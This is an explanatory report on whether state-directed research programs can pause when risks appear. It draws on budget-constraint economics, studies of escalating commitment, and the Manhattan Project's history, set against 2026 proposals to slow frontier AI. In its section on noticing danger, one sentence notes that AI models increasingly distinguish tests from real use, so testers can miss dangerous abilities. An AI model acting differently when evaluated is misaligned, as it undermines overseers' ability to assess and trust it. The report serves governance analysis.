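# Can centrally mobilized national research programs slow down or pause when risks appear?

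## What counts as a national research program, and what counts as stopping one?

A centrally mobilized program is research that a state directs and mainly pays for, toward one stated goal and under one chain of command. The best-known American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Market-driven research is the work of competing firms that expect to profit from it, whether or not a government regulates them. Such firms produce most new drugs and cars, as well as the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. How well each arrangement can stop became a practical question in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the commentator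 Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints their statement.

### State programs and competing firms

A research program can have a large public budget without being centrally mobilized. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) compares the first two projects with federal energy research since the oil shocks of the 1970s. The energy research cost the most, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 fiscal years, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. But it had several goals rather than one, and they sometimes conflicted: a diversity of energy sources, commercially viable technology and environmental protection. Its eventual customers were private buyers, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

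Mowery, Nelson and Martin, three innovation scholars writing for the British foundation Nesta, also treat control as central, noting that federal agencies designed, funded and managed both projects. In 1987 the economist Henry Ergas called national systems that work this way "mission-oriented," and *Classifying Technology Policy from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Cantner and Pyka, 1999) lists centralization and concentrated policy support as their characteristics.

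Who buys the result probably also affects how easily a program can be stopped. If the state is the only buyer, the work ends when the state stops buying, but if millions of people will pay for the result, most of the work may continue after one funder withdraws.

Most real cases are mixed:

- The Army ran the Manhattan Project, but the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford.
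- Grumman, an aircraft maker, built Apollo's lunar module under contract to NASA.
- American utilities run nuclear reactors for profit, under federal license.
- The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980, put public money behind large plants that industry was unwilling to build alone.

This report classifies a program as centrally mobilized or market-driven by who funds and directs it. Apollo counts as centrally mobilized even though it used contractors. A licensed utility is still market-driven when a regulator oversees it.

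### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and companies build nearly all of them. Industry produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. Chinese companies also train large models.

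A training run turns data and computing power into a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the model is a network of connected nodes, and training algorithms adjust the strength of the connections whenever it makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training then refines the model for particular uses.

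The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the research behind it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that roughly 10% of it went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Three companies are a small sample, but these figures imply that a company can halt its final training run and carry on with most of its research.

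Some of the people who build AI systems want the option to slow down because they expect AI to take over AI research. Their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier," warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says the tools for a slowdown do not exist, but it does not ask for an immediate one.

Officials often describe the US frontier AI industry as if it were a state program. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons (2026), who collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of private companies make the consequential decisions about release. *Safety Features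 for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a centralized project as a single project under the government's direct control, possibly with so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. By the definitions above, frontier AI in the United States remains market-driven, though the government has begun to intervene. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

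### Pausing, slowing, redirecting, cancelling

People use "stop" for at least four different things. A pause halts work with the intention, or at least the option, of resuming it. A slowdown continues the work at a deliberately lower speed. A redirection keeps the people and the money but changes the goal or the method. A cancellation ends the program for good.

Clinical trials have official labels for different kinds of stopping. On the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, a "suspended" trial has stopped early but may start again, a "terminated" trial has stopped early and will not restart, and a "withdrawn" trial stopped before it enrolled anyone, according to definitions reprinted by the University of North Carolina. Weapons and AI programs have no such registry, so outsiders may learn only years later whether a pause was really a cancellation.

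Proposals for stopping AI development differ in how the stop would end. Under Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the scenario as an example of reciprocal restraint. The halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) has no set end date, and development resumes if humanity has justified confidence that it will not cause catastrophe. Reaching that confidence would probably take years or decades of research, so the halt could become a cancellation without anyone deciding to cancel. Narrow uses of AI in biology and medicine could continue during the halt.

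A limit on the computing power that developers may use for training is a slowdown, which is weaker than a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that even a limit below current practice would not pause development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. AI companies prefer the word "pacing," and Mowshowitz attributes the statement's long list of signers partly to that word's distance from "pause" and "shutdown."

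Redirection is the easiest of the four to overlook. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which had aimed at "machines that think," and moved the funding to applied work such as modeling nuclear explosions. Computing research continued, but without the original goal. Matthijs Maas lists the case among dozens of others in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or gave up.

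### Grounds for stopping

Danger is only one reason programs stop. They also end because they cost too much, because they fail, because their purpose disappears, or because a new government does not want them. Often several of these reasons apply at once. When the Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed in 1986, energy prices had fallen, the plants raised environmental problems, the Reagan administration did not support the program, and it had been badly run. The Congressional Research Service lists all four causes without ranking them, so the closure could be cited as an example of a program stopped over environmental harm or of one stopped by falling energy prices.

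The reason for stopping a program matters because governments need different abilities to act on different reasons. Any treasury can see a budget overrun, and the state has a strong incentive to act because it pays the bill. A danger may be uncertain, and it often involves external harm, meaning damage to people other than those who make the decisions and profit from the program. A government that is good at canceling expensive failures may therefore still be bad at stopping a program that works but is dangerous.

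### The five steps of a halt

A warning sign is evidence, available before or during the work, that the work may cause serious harm or has lost its purpose. Five things have to happen for a warning sign to lead to a halt.

1. **Someone notices the danger.** This is hard with AI, because capabilities change quickly and evidence of harm comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may lock in useless rules, and those who wait for proof leave people exposed. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

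2. **The news reaches a decision-maker.** During the Manhattan Project the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank check. By the account of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, they were completely in the dark about it. The people with the power to cut off the money had no warning to act on.

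3. **That person has both the power and the motive to act.** Power can erode before anyone needs it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as something for governments to preserve: if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks, they would still have the capacity to restrict it. Its example is a regime in which AI chips sit in monitored data centers and officials track the production of new ones. Motive is a separate problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree a slowdown may become necessary, while none can afford to brake alone.

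4. **People carry out the order.** This depends on what the order covers and who receives it. An order against one training run leaves the experiments going. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government could send its order to the developer, to the owner of the chips, or to both.

5. **The halt holds.** Chips and methods do not stand still while development does. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone observes, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start. That puts more weight on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A fixed end date has a cost of its own. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend the remaining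 time preparing for a larger effort afterwards.

The following sections assess each case by these five steps and by the time from warning to halt. A state may complete all five steps but take ten years to do so, which would be fast enough for some reactors but too slow for a training run that lasts three months.

A single chain of command plausibly helps with the fourth step, since one order reaches everyone. Its effect on the second step is less clear, because the same chain can keep bad news from reaching the top. Competition also has mixed effects, because rivals have reason to expose each other's failures but also to keep going.

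### Why the record is hard to read

History offers many cases, but the famous ones are mostly programs that nobody stopped, so they are not a fair sample. People who want a model for urgent research usually cite the Manhattan Project, which is famous because the bomb worked. As Gross and Sampat (2022) point out, the bomb program was one of dozens in a wider effort that the Office of Scientific Research and Development started and managed during the Second World War, and few people now cite that office.

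Abandoned projects leave much less behind. Few people remember that American planners wanted half a billion copper needles in orbit as an artificial ionosphere for radio, or that the physicist Edward Teller envisioned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Both appear in the survey by Maas, who adds that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. He suspects that his list is too short, since it can include only publicly documented cases. Secrecy makes this worse for state programs, because a classified project that ended early may have left no public trace, whereas a company's cancelled product may at least show up in its accounts or in the trade press.

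Counting every abandoned technology as a success for caution overstates how often warnings work, because many were abandoned for other reasons. Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint because, when a state declines to build something, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. The number of forgotten cases supports him, but the reasons for stopping support him less. His list includes an Indian weapons program delayed by bureaucratic infighting, electric cars that lost out because people liked touring, and English sawmills that investors avoided because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. By his account, genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure explains only "a few cases."

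The conditions that helped in the past may also be missing now. Maas names several that seem to have made it easier for one country to hold back on its own: a distant and uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution with strong ownership of the technology, and public aversion. He finds them weak or absent in AI, where companies sell each generation of models while they train the next. A centrally mobilized program has, by definition, something close to single ownership, which is a reason to expect such programs to stop more easily. But Maas draws these conditions from cases of restraint, so testing the idea also requires looking at programs that had a single owner and a clear warning and went ahead anyway.

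## Why do funders keep paying for projects they should stop?

Economists who studied socialist economies found that an owner who can always stop a project can usually also afford to rescue it, and that the people running the project know this. This weakens the apparent advantage of single ownership when something goes wrong, which is that one owner can end a program with one decision.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint in work published in 1979 and 1980. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it closes when it runs out of money. In the socialist economies Kornai studied, state firms that ran out of money got subsidies, credit or price supports, so their managers had little reason to worry about losses. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, highlight two features of his account. Funders renegotiated a firm's budget after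 the fact, and they had a close administrative relationship with the firm. Capitalist governments sometimes do the same, as when the US government bailed out the savings and loan industry. A research project has a soft budget constraint when its funder cannot refuse it more money after it has disappointed.

### A project that costs 2 and returns 1.4

Many explanations of soft budgets are political, for example that governments rescue failing firms to avoid unemployment or unrest. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) offers an economic explanation, in which the funder behaves sensibly at every step and still ends up paying for bad projects.

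Suppose that project leaders apply to a single bank for money. In this illustration, a good project costs 1, finishes in one period and returns 1.5. A bad project costs 1, then needs 1 more before it returns 1.4. The leader knows from the start which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first unit. The bank takes all the returns. The leader benefits from finishing, for example through a better reputation. If the bank cuts her off, she is slightly worse off than if she had not applied, because she has put in effort for nothing.

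| Outcome | Bank | Project leader |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Bad project, abandoned | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Bad project, finished | −0.6 | +0.2 |

By the time the bank learns that a project is bad, the first unit is a sunk cost that it cannot recover. If it stops, it loses 1, but if it spends another 1 and collects 1.4, it loses only 0.6. The bank therefore finishes the project, even though it would not have funded a project it knew to be bad from the start.

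The bank would do better if it could credibly announce in advance that it will never pay for a second period. But nobody would believe it, because after the first period both the bank and the leader would gain from funding a second one. Leaders with bad projects therefore apply along with everyone else. If seven applicants in ten have good projects, the bank makes 3.5 on those seven and loses 1.8 on the other three.

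Now suppose that each lender has only 1 unit, so the first lender needs a second to finish a bad project. Finding one should be possible, since another 1 still brings in 1.4, but that return depends on supervision. Suppose the finished project sells for 1.9 if it works and for nothing if it doesn't. Careful supervision costs the first lender 0.5 and ensures that the project works. Without it, the chance is one in two. A bank that owned the whole project would supervise, because spending 0.5 would raise the expected sale price by 0.95.

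But the new lender wants at least 1 of the 1.9, which leaves at most 0.9 for the first lender. Supervision now raises the first lender's expected takings by at most 0.45, less than the 0.5 it costs, so the first lender doesn't supervise. The new lender can't observe this but can infer it. Without supervision, an even chance of 1.9 is worth only 0.95, so the new lender refuses to put in 1 and the project ends. Leaders with bad projects expect this and don't apply, so the lenders keep the 3.5 and avoid the 1.8 loss.

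The result depends on the new lender being unable to check the first lender's work. Dewatripont and Maskin mention another idea from finance that leads to the same conclusion: the more parties have to agree to a rescue, the harder it is to arrange.

### Which funders are softest?

Governments are probably more willing than banks to keep funding a failing project. If the second unit of funding will return only 0.9, a profit-seeking bank stops, because it would lose 0.1 by continuing. A government that counts the leader's benefit of 0.2 as part of the public good gets a total of 1.1 for the 1 it spends, so it continues. As Maskin and Xu point out, a government that also cares about employment has even more reason to continue. And a government that can print money rarely has to stop because it runs out.

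The funder's decision also depends on what else it could do with the money. Maskin and Xu describe a model by the economists Berglof and Roland in which a bank refuses to rescue a bad project if enough good new ones are available. With the numbers above, a bank that has one unit left gains 0.4 by finishing the bad project and 0.5 by starting a good one. A centrally mobilized program has one stated goal, so its managers probably have fewer alternatives than the head of research at a large company.

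State ownership doesn't always mean a single central budget, though. China moved much of its taxing and spending power to local governments even before the reforms of the late 1970s. Qian and Xu argued in 1993 that this hardened enterprises' budgets, because a local government with limited funds couldn't bail out every one that lost money. By this reasoning, a Chinese program funded by a city should be easier to close than one funded by Beijing.

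Hard budgets also discourage some slow projects that are worth finishing, such as one that costs 2 and returns 3. Small lenders have the same trouble refinancing these, so capable leaders choose quicker and less valuable work. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could help explain why American and British firms seemed more short-sighted than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on long relationships with banks. If market-driven research does stop sooner, it also stops some projects that were worth finishing.

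### Screening early because stopping late is hard

A state that expects trouble stopping projects can try to choose them more carefully. Qian and Xu argue in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998) that centralized economies did this and lost good ideas as a result.

In their model, nobody knows at the start whether a project will be cheap or expensive. The funder pays for a research stage, during which the project's leader finds out. The funder finds out only after paying for the next stage, development. An expensive project then needs a third payment. This payment is smaller than the expected revenue, but the three payments together are larger. A single funder makes the third payment for the same reason as the bank above. If the leader expects this, she keeps quiet after the research stage and carries on. If she expects several funders to refuse the third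 payment, she stops as soon as she learns the project is expensive, because she gains nothing by working on something they will abandon.

A project leader's silence may matter more for safety than the wasted money, because the people closest to the work are often the first to see a warning sign. Qian and Xu model leaders who hide costs, not dangers, but a leader who will get her funding anyway has the same reason to hide both.

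Since the state can't rely on stopping bad projects later, it consults experts and holds committee meetings before approving a project. This takes time and leads it to reject some promising projects. *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992), an earlier version of the argument, describes innovation as "too-early-to know" at the start and, under central funding, "too-late-to stop" afterwards. A central funder may also run fewer projects in parallel, so it has fewer alternatives if its first choice fails.

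Early screening works best when experts already understand the field. Maskin and Xu use this to explain why the Soviet Union did well in aerospace, where the physics was familiar, and badly in computing, where the science was new. The contrast is weak evidence for the theory because the industries could have differed for other reasons, such as the very high military priority Soviet leaders gave rockets. If the theory is right, a state should be fairly good at refusing dangers it can foresee and bad at responding to those that appear partway through a project. Frontier AI resembles early computing in that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

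### Funders who can't agree on a rescue

Private funders can sometimes arrange their funding so that a failing project is hard to rescue. Huang and Xu (1998) used this idea in *Soft budget constraint and the optimal choices of research and development projects financing* to explain why large firms pay for some research alone and share the cost of other research with outsiders.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures*, describe a gene therapy project for heart disease. A drug company knows the market for heart drugs, and a venture capital firm knows what gene therapies cost to make. If the project disappoints, the partners could aim the therapy at fewer heart diseases or combine it with conventional treatment. The right choice depends on what both of them know, but each prefers a different plan and has reason to slant what it tells the other.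 If picking the wrong plan would be expensive enough, they do better to close the project. A single owner would gather both pieces of information, choose the better plan and keep going.

Joint funding has its own drawbacks because outside investors know less about a project than its leader does, so it is mainly worthwhile when a project is very uncertain. A company that can predict the result fairly well does better to pay for the work itself.

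Guo and colleagues tested the theory on new drugs. They studied the 271 firms that won US approval for at least one new molecular entity, a drug with a novel active ingredient, between 1998 and 2018. For each firm and year, they counted the research alliances the firm had formed five to ten years earlier. Ten more alliances were associated with a 1.9% higher chance of winning an approval. For publicly traded firms, the figure was 1.6% after they controlled for size, profitability and research spending. The results were similar when they counted alliances formed five to fifteen years earlier.

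This fits the theory but is indirect evidence about stopping projects. The study counted approved drugs, not abandoned ones, and a firm with more alliances has more chances to succeed even if it never stops a project early. The sample also excludes firms that formed alliances but got no drug approved. Records of terminated clinical trials would be a more direct test.

The study also found that no firm from a current or former socialist economy, including China, had a new molecular entity approved in those 21 years. Soon afterwards, in 2019, American regulators approved zanubrutinib, a cancer drug from BeiGene, a company founded in Beijing. BeiGene had raised its money from private investors, so its success is stronger evidence against generalizing about China than against the theory about funders.

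The theory applies to big companies as well as to states. Guo and colleagues cite research on why large drug companies struggle to end failing projects, and argue that a very large corporation shares some features of a centralized economy. A technology company that funds research from its own profits is in the position of the single bank, while a start-up that has to find new investors every year is closer to the borrower with many small lenders. The number of independent funders may therefore be a better predictor of how easily a project stops than whether the state or a company owns it.

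### When finishing loses money too

In the model, the funder continues because finishing pays from that point on. People also continue when it doesn't.

For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as executives handing out research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves and saw it fail gave that division about $13 million. The other groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course because one is responsible for choosing it.

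Staw later found a similar pattern in real banks, where more was at stake than in a classroom exercise. With Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, he followed 132 California banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. If the same holds for research, replacing the person who started a program should make it easier to stop. Elections regularly replace government leaders, and boards can replace company executives.

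Money already spent, like personal responsibility, makes people more willing to continue a project, even though it can't change what further spending will buy. This is called the sunk cost effect. In an experiment that Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published in 1985, people imagined running a company that could develop a plane invisible to radar, after a rival had brought out a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of its $10 million budget on the plane, 85% chose to spend the last million. When the plane was only a suggestion and the company had $1 million to spend, 17% chose to spend it. The rival's plane was just as good in both versions.

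Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the evidence in *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects* (1999), whose title refers to the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. They found little sign of the sunk cost effect in animals or young children, and suggested that adults misapply a learned rule against waste. If so, the effect should influence both executives and ministers. A company may still correct the mistake sooner, because its investors can refuse to pay for it.

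Large projects also leave behind plants and skills that outlast their original purpose. The historian Thomas Hughes called this technological momentum, and one of his main cases was the German chemical firm BASF, a private company. Before and during the First World War, BASF built high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for fertilizer and explosives. After the war, its engineers applied the same skills to making methanol, and then gasoline from coal. The gasoline could not compete with cheap oil. By then BASF was part of the combine IG Farben, which turned to the new Nazi government, and in December 1933 the government guaranteed a price for the gasoline. Hughes's detailed history covers a project that survived and does not measure the strength of this effect, but it shows how a market-driven company with idle plants and specialized staff can seek state support.

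The people who get the contracts also help keep public programs going. In another model that Maskin and Xu summarize, the economist David Li gives the project's leader a say in whether it continues. Suppose again that spending 1 more will bring in only 0.9. The bank would save 0.1 by stopping, but the leader would lose 0.3, the difference between finishing and being cut off. If either of them can insist on continuing, the bank would have to pay the leader 0.3 to agree to stop. That is more than the 0.1 it would save, so it lets the project run.

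In the United States, members of Congress can play the leader's role. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six federal programs to develop commercial technology, including the space shuttle and synthetic fuels. They judged that only one, a satellite program, had clearly met its aims and been worth the effort. In their account, a program first draws support for what it promises. Once construction begins, the money goes to particular districts, whose representatives then defend the program whether or not it is working. Spreading contracts across districts makes cancellation harder and later, but Congress still cancelled some of the six programs, including the American supersonic airliner. Six programs are too few to estimate this effect precisely.

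### When the dangerous project makes money

All of this concerns projects that lose money. If a dangerous project is very profitable, a hard budget constraint won't stop it, because new lenders will compete to fund it. Frontier AI could be such a project, since customers pay for the same capabilities that worry its developers.

A simple inequality illustrates the difference. It is not a result from the literature. Let G be what a firm still expects to gain by continuing. Let H be the external harm it may cause, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Let s be the share of that harm that comes back to the firm through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A firm that considers only its own accounts continues as long as

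G > s × H

Suppose G is 2, H is 10 and s is one tenth. The firm gains 2 and bears only 1 of the harm, so it continues, even though other people lose five times as much as it gains. It would stop only if it had to bear more than a fifth of the harm.

The share is likely to be smallest for the worst disasters, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. If the damages from a disaster would already bankrupt a company, a disaster ten times worse would cost its owners nothing more. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment proof problem in 1986.

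A state may count more of the harm than a firm does, because the people harmed are often its own voters, taxpayers and soldiers. If it counts half, it weighs a harm of 5 against a gain of 2 and stops. But a state may also expect to gain more. If military advantage raises G from 2 to 6, it continues. It can also reduce the political backlash by hiding the harm, since people who don't know that a program has injured them can't vote against it or sue. Firms hide harm too, but they can't classify their accidents as state secrets. Neither a firm nor a state has much reason to count harm to foreigners.

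Rivals weaken the case for stopping even for a firm that cares about strangers as much as about its owners. Such a firm would compare its gain with the harm that stopping would prevent. Suppose a project brings the firm 2 units of gain and causes 10 units of harm. If a competitor would cause 9 of those 10 units anyway, stopping prevents only 1, which is less than the 2 the firm would give up. A state racing another state can reason the same way.

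Law can turn a danger into a financial loss. If courts or regulators raised the firm's share of the harm to three tenths, continuing would cost it 3 and gain it 2. Outside investors would then have a reason to refuse more money, and the discipline that Dewatripont and Maskin describe would promote safety. This requires someone to estimate the harm and charge for it before it happens, which is difficult for a technology with no accident record. It also works much less well on a state program, because taxpayers pay the damages rather than the officials who decide whether to continue. Stopping a state program therefore requires those officials, or someone with power over them, to conclude that the danger outweighs the goal.

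## Did the atomic and hydrogen bomb programs stop when their reasons or risks changed?

The Manhattan Project continued after it lost its original reason. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence knew that Germany would not, but the project went on to test its first bomb in July 1945.

### What people knew by late 1944

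The best evidence about the German bomb program came from Alsos, an Army unit that followed the front through Europe looking for German nuclear research. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, realized after the Allies captured Strasbourg that there was no German bomb. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, recounts that the Army did not tell the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, though most of them came to assume it. When Goudsmit remarked to an officer on General Groves's staff that the Allies would not have to use their own bomb now, the officer replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it."

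There had been weaker signs for some time. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggests that they were not busy with a crash program. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about one of these papers. Taken at face value, the paper implied that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it could be a deception. Popp, de Klerk and Reed, who discuss the letter in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (2026), think the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically.

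Most of the money had been spent by the time the German threat disappeared. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion in the dollars of the time. Only $15 million of this was spent before Groves took over in September 1942, and 51% was spent in 1944 alone. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944. Roughly two thirds of the money paid for construction, and the plants were only just starting up when the threat disappeared. The first plutonium reactor at Hanford began operating in September 1944, and the largest uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, received its first gas in January 1945. With so much already spent, the cost of finishing was small compared with what officials hoped to gain.

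Officials had also found other uses for the bomb. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first one on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves discussed the project's future with the undersecretary of war. In his record of the conversation, which Byers (2002) quotes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Groves wrote that they agreed Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. He also worried that holding back would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

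### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944, he recalled, Groves said over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. In remarks quoted in the book *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed for most of that year because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

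In 1985 Rotblat wrote about why others had stayed, in an article that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. The reason he heard most often was that people were curious whether the calculations were right and would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection after forty years, and his disagreement with those who stayed may have affected it.

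His departure had no effect on the others because they did not know the reason for it. Security officers responded to his request to leave with a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets. He showed that they had invented much of it, but they still insisted that he keep his reason secret. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Nobody at Los Alamos slowed down after Germany surrendered, according to Robert Wilson, who led experimental physics there, and he knew of no one who had quit. Wilson had earlier organized a meeting at the laboratory on what the bomb would mean for civilization. Oppenheimer argued at such meetings that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because people had to see the weapon to understand the danger. Wilson accepted this argument and later regretted doing so.

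### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project and was on vacation there. Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

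The air could not keep burning if it always lost heat faster than fusion added it. It loses heat when electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and judged the danger extremely small.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report, LA-602. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. An actual bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

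But they wrote this report in 1946, the year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, add that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge built an accelerator to do so. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than assumed in the report.

There is no good evidence that anyone set a limit for this risk in advance, although a popular version of the story includes one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) found no such probability in LA-602 and no way to derive one from it. He still thinks Compton probably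 gave Buck the number, since Compton never corrected her. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, reports that Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood. Ball also doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 book.

The physicists took the warning seriously and got the right answer, but Ord thinks they were too easily satisfied because they checked their own work in secret while hoping to build the weapon. He compares this with a mistake at Los Alamos in 1954, when scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield the equivalent of 5 million tons of TNT. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. He suggests that a second team should have worked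 on the ignition problem independently, and that another group should have been assigned to argue against the bomb.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Other warnings concerned what would happen after the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was sympathetic, but Churchill refused, and that September the two leaders rejected the idea. In the spring of 1945 Szilard tried to see Roosevelt about the same danger, but the President died first. Szilard then met Byrnes, who thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

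In Chicago, where most of the urgent work was over, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists. In their report of 11 June 1945, they predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Compton sent the report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson with a note in which he played it down and promised a response from a panel of four senior scientists, including himself and Oppenheimer. Four days later the panel wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The report probably came too late in any case, because the committee advising Stimson had recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

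Szilard tried once more in July, when he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms and still refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to the Army. Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman never saw it.

In these warnings, Franck's group and Szilard's petitioners sought to influence how the government used the bomb, not to end the program, and they wrote when the first bomb was nearly ready. The single chain of command made even these limited requests easy to block, because Compton and Groves could decide which requests to pass up and when. Roosevelt had also decided in 1941 to leave policy to a small committee and keep the project's scientists out of it.

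### Germany's decision in 1942

Germany decided against building a bomb much earlier and for different reasons. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, it ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to help in the war. The army handed its uranium project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb was not worth pursuing and backed the V-2 rocket. Small-scale work on reactors continued.

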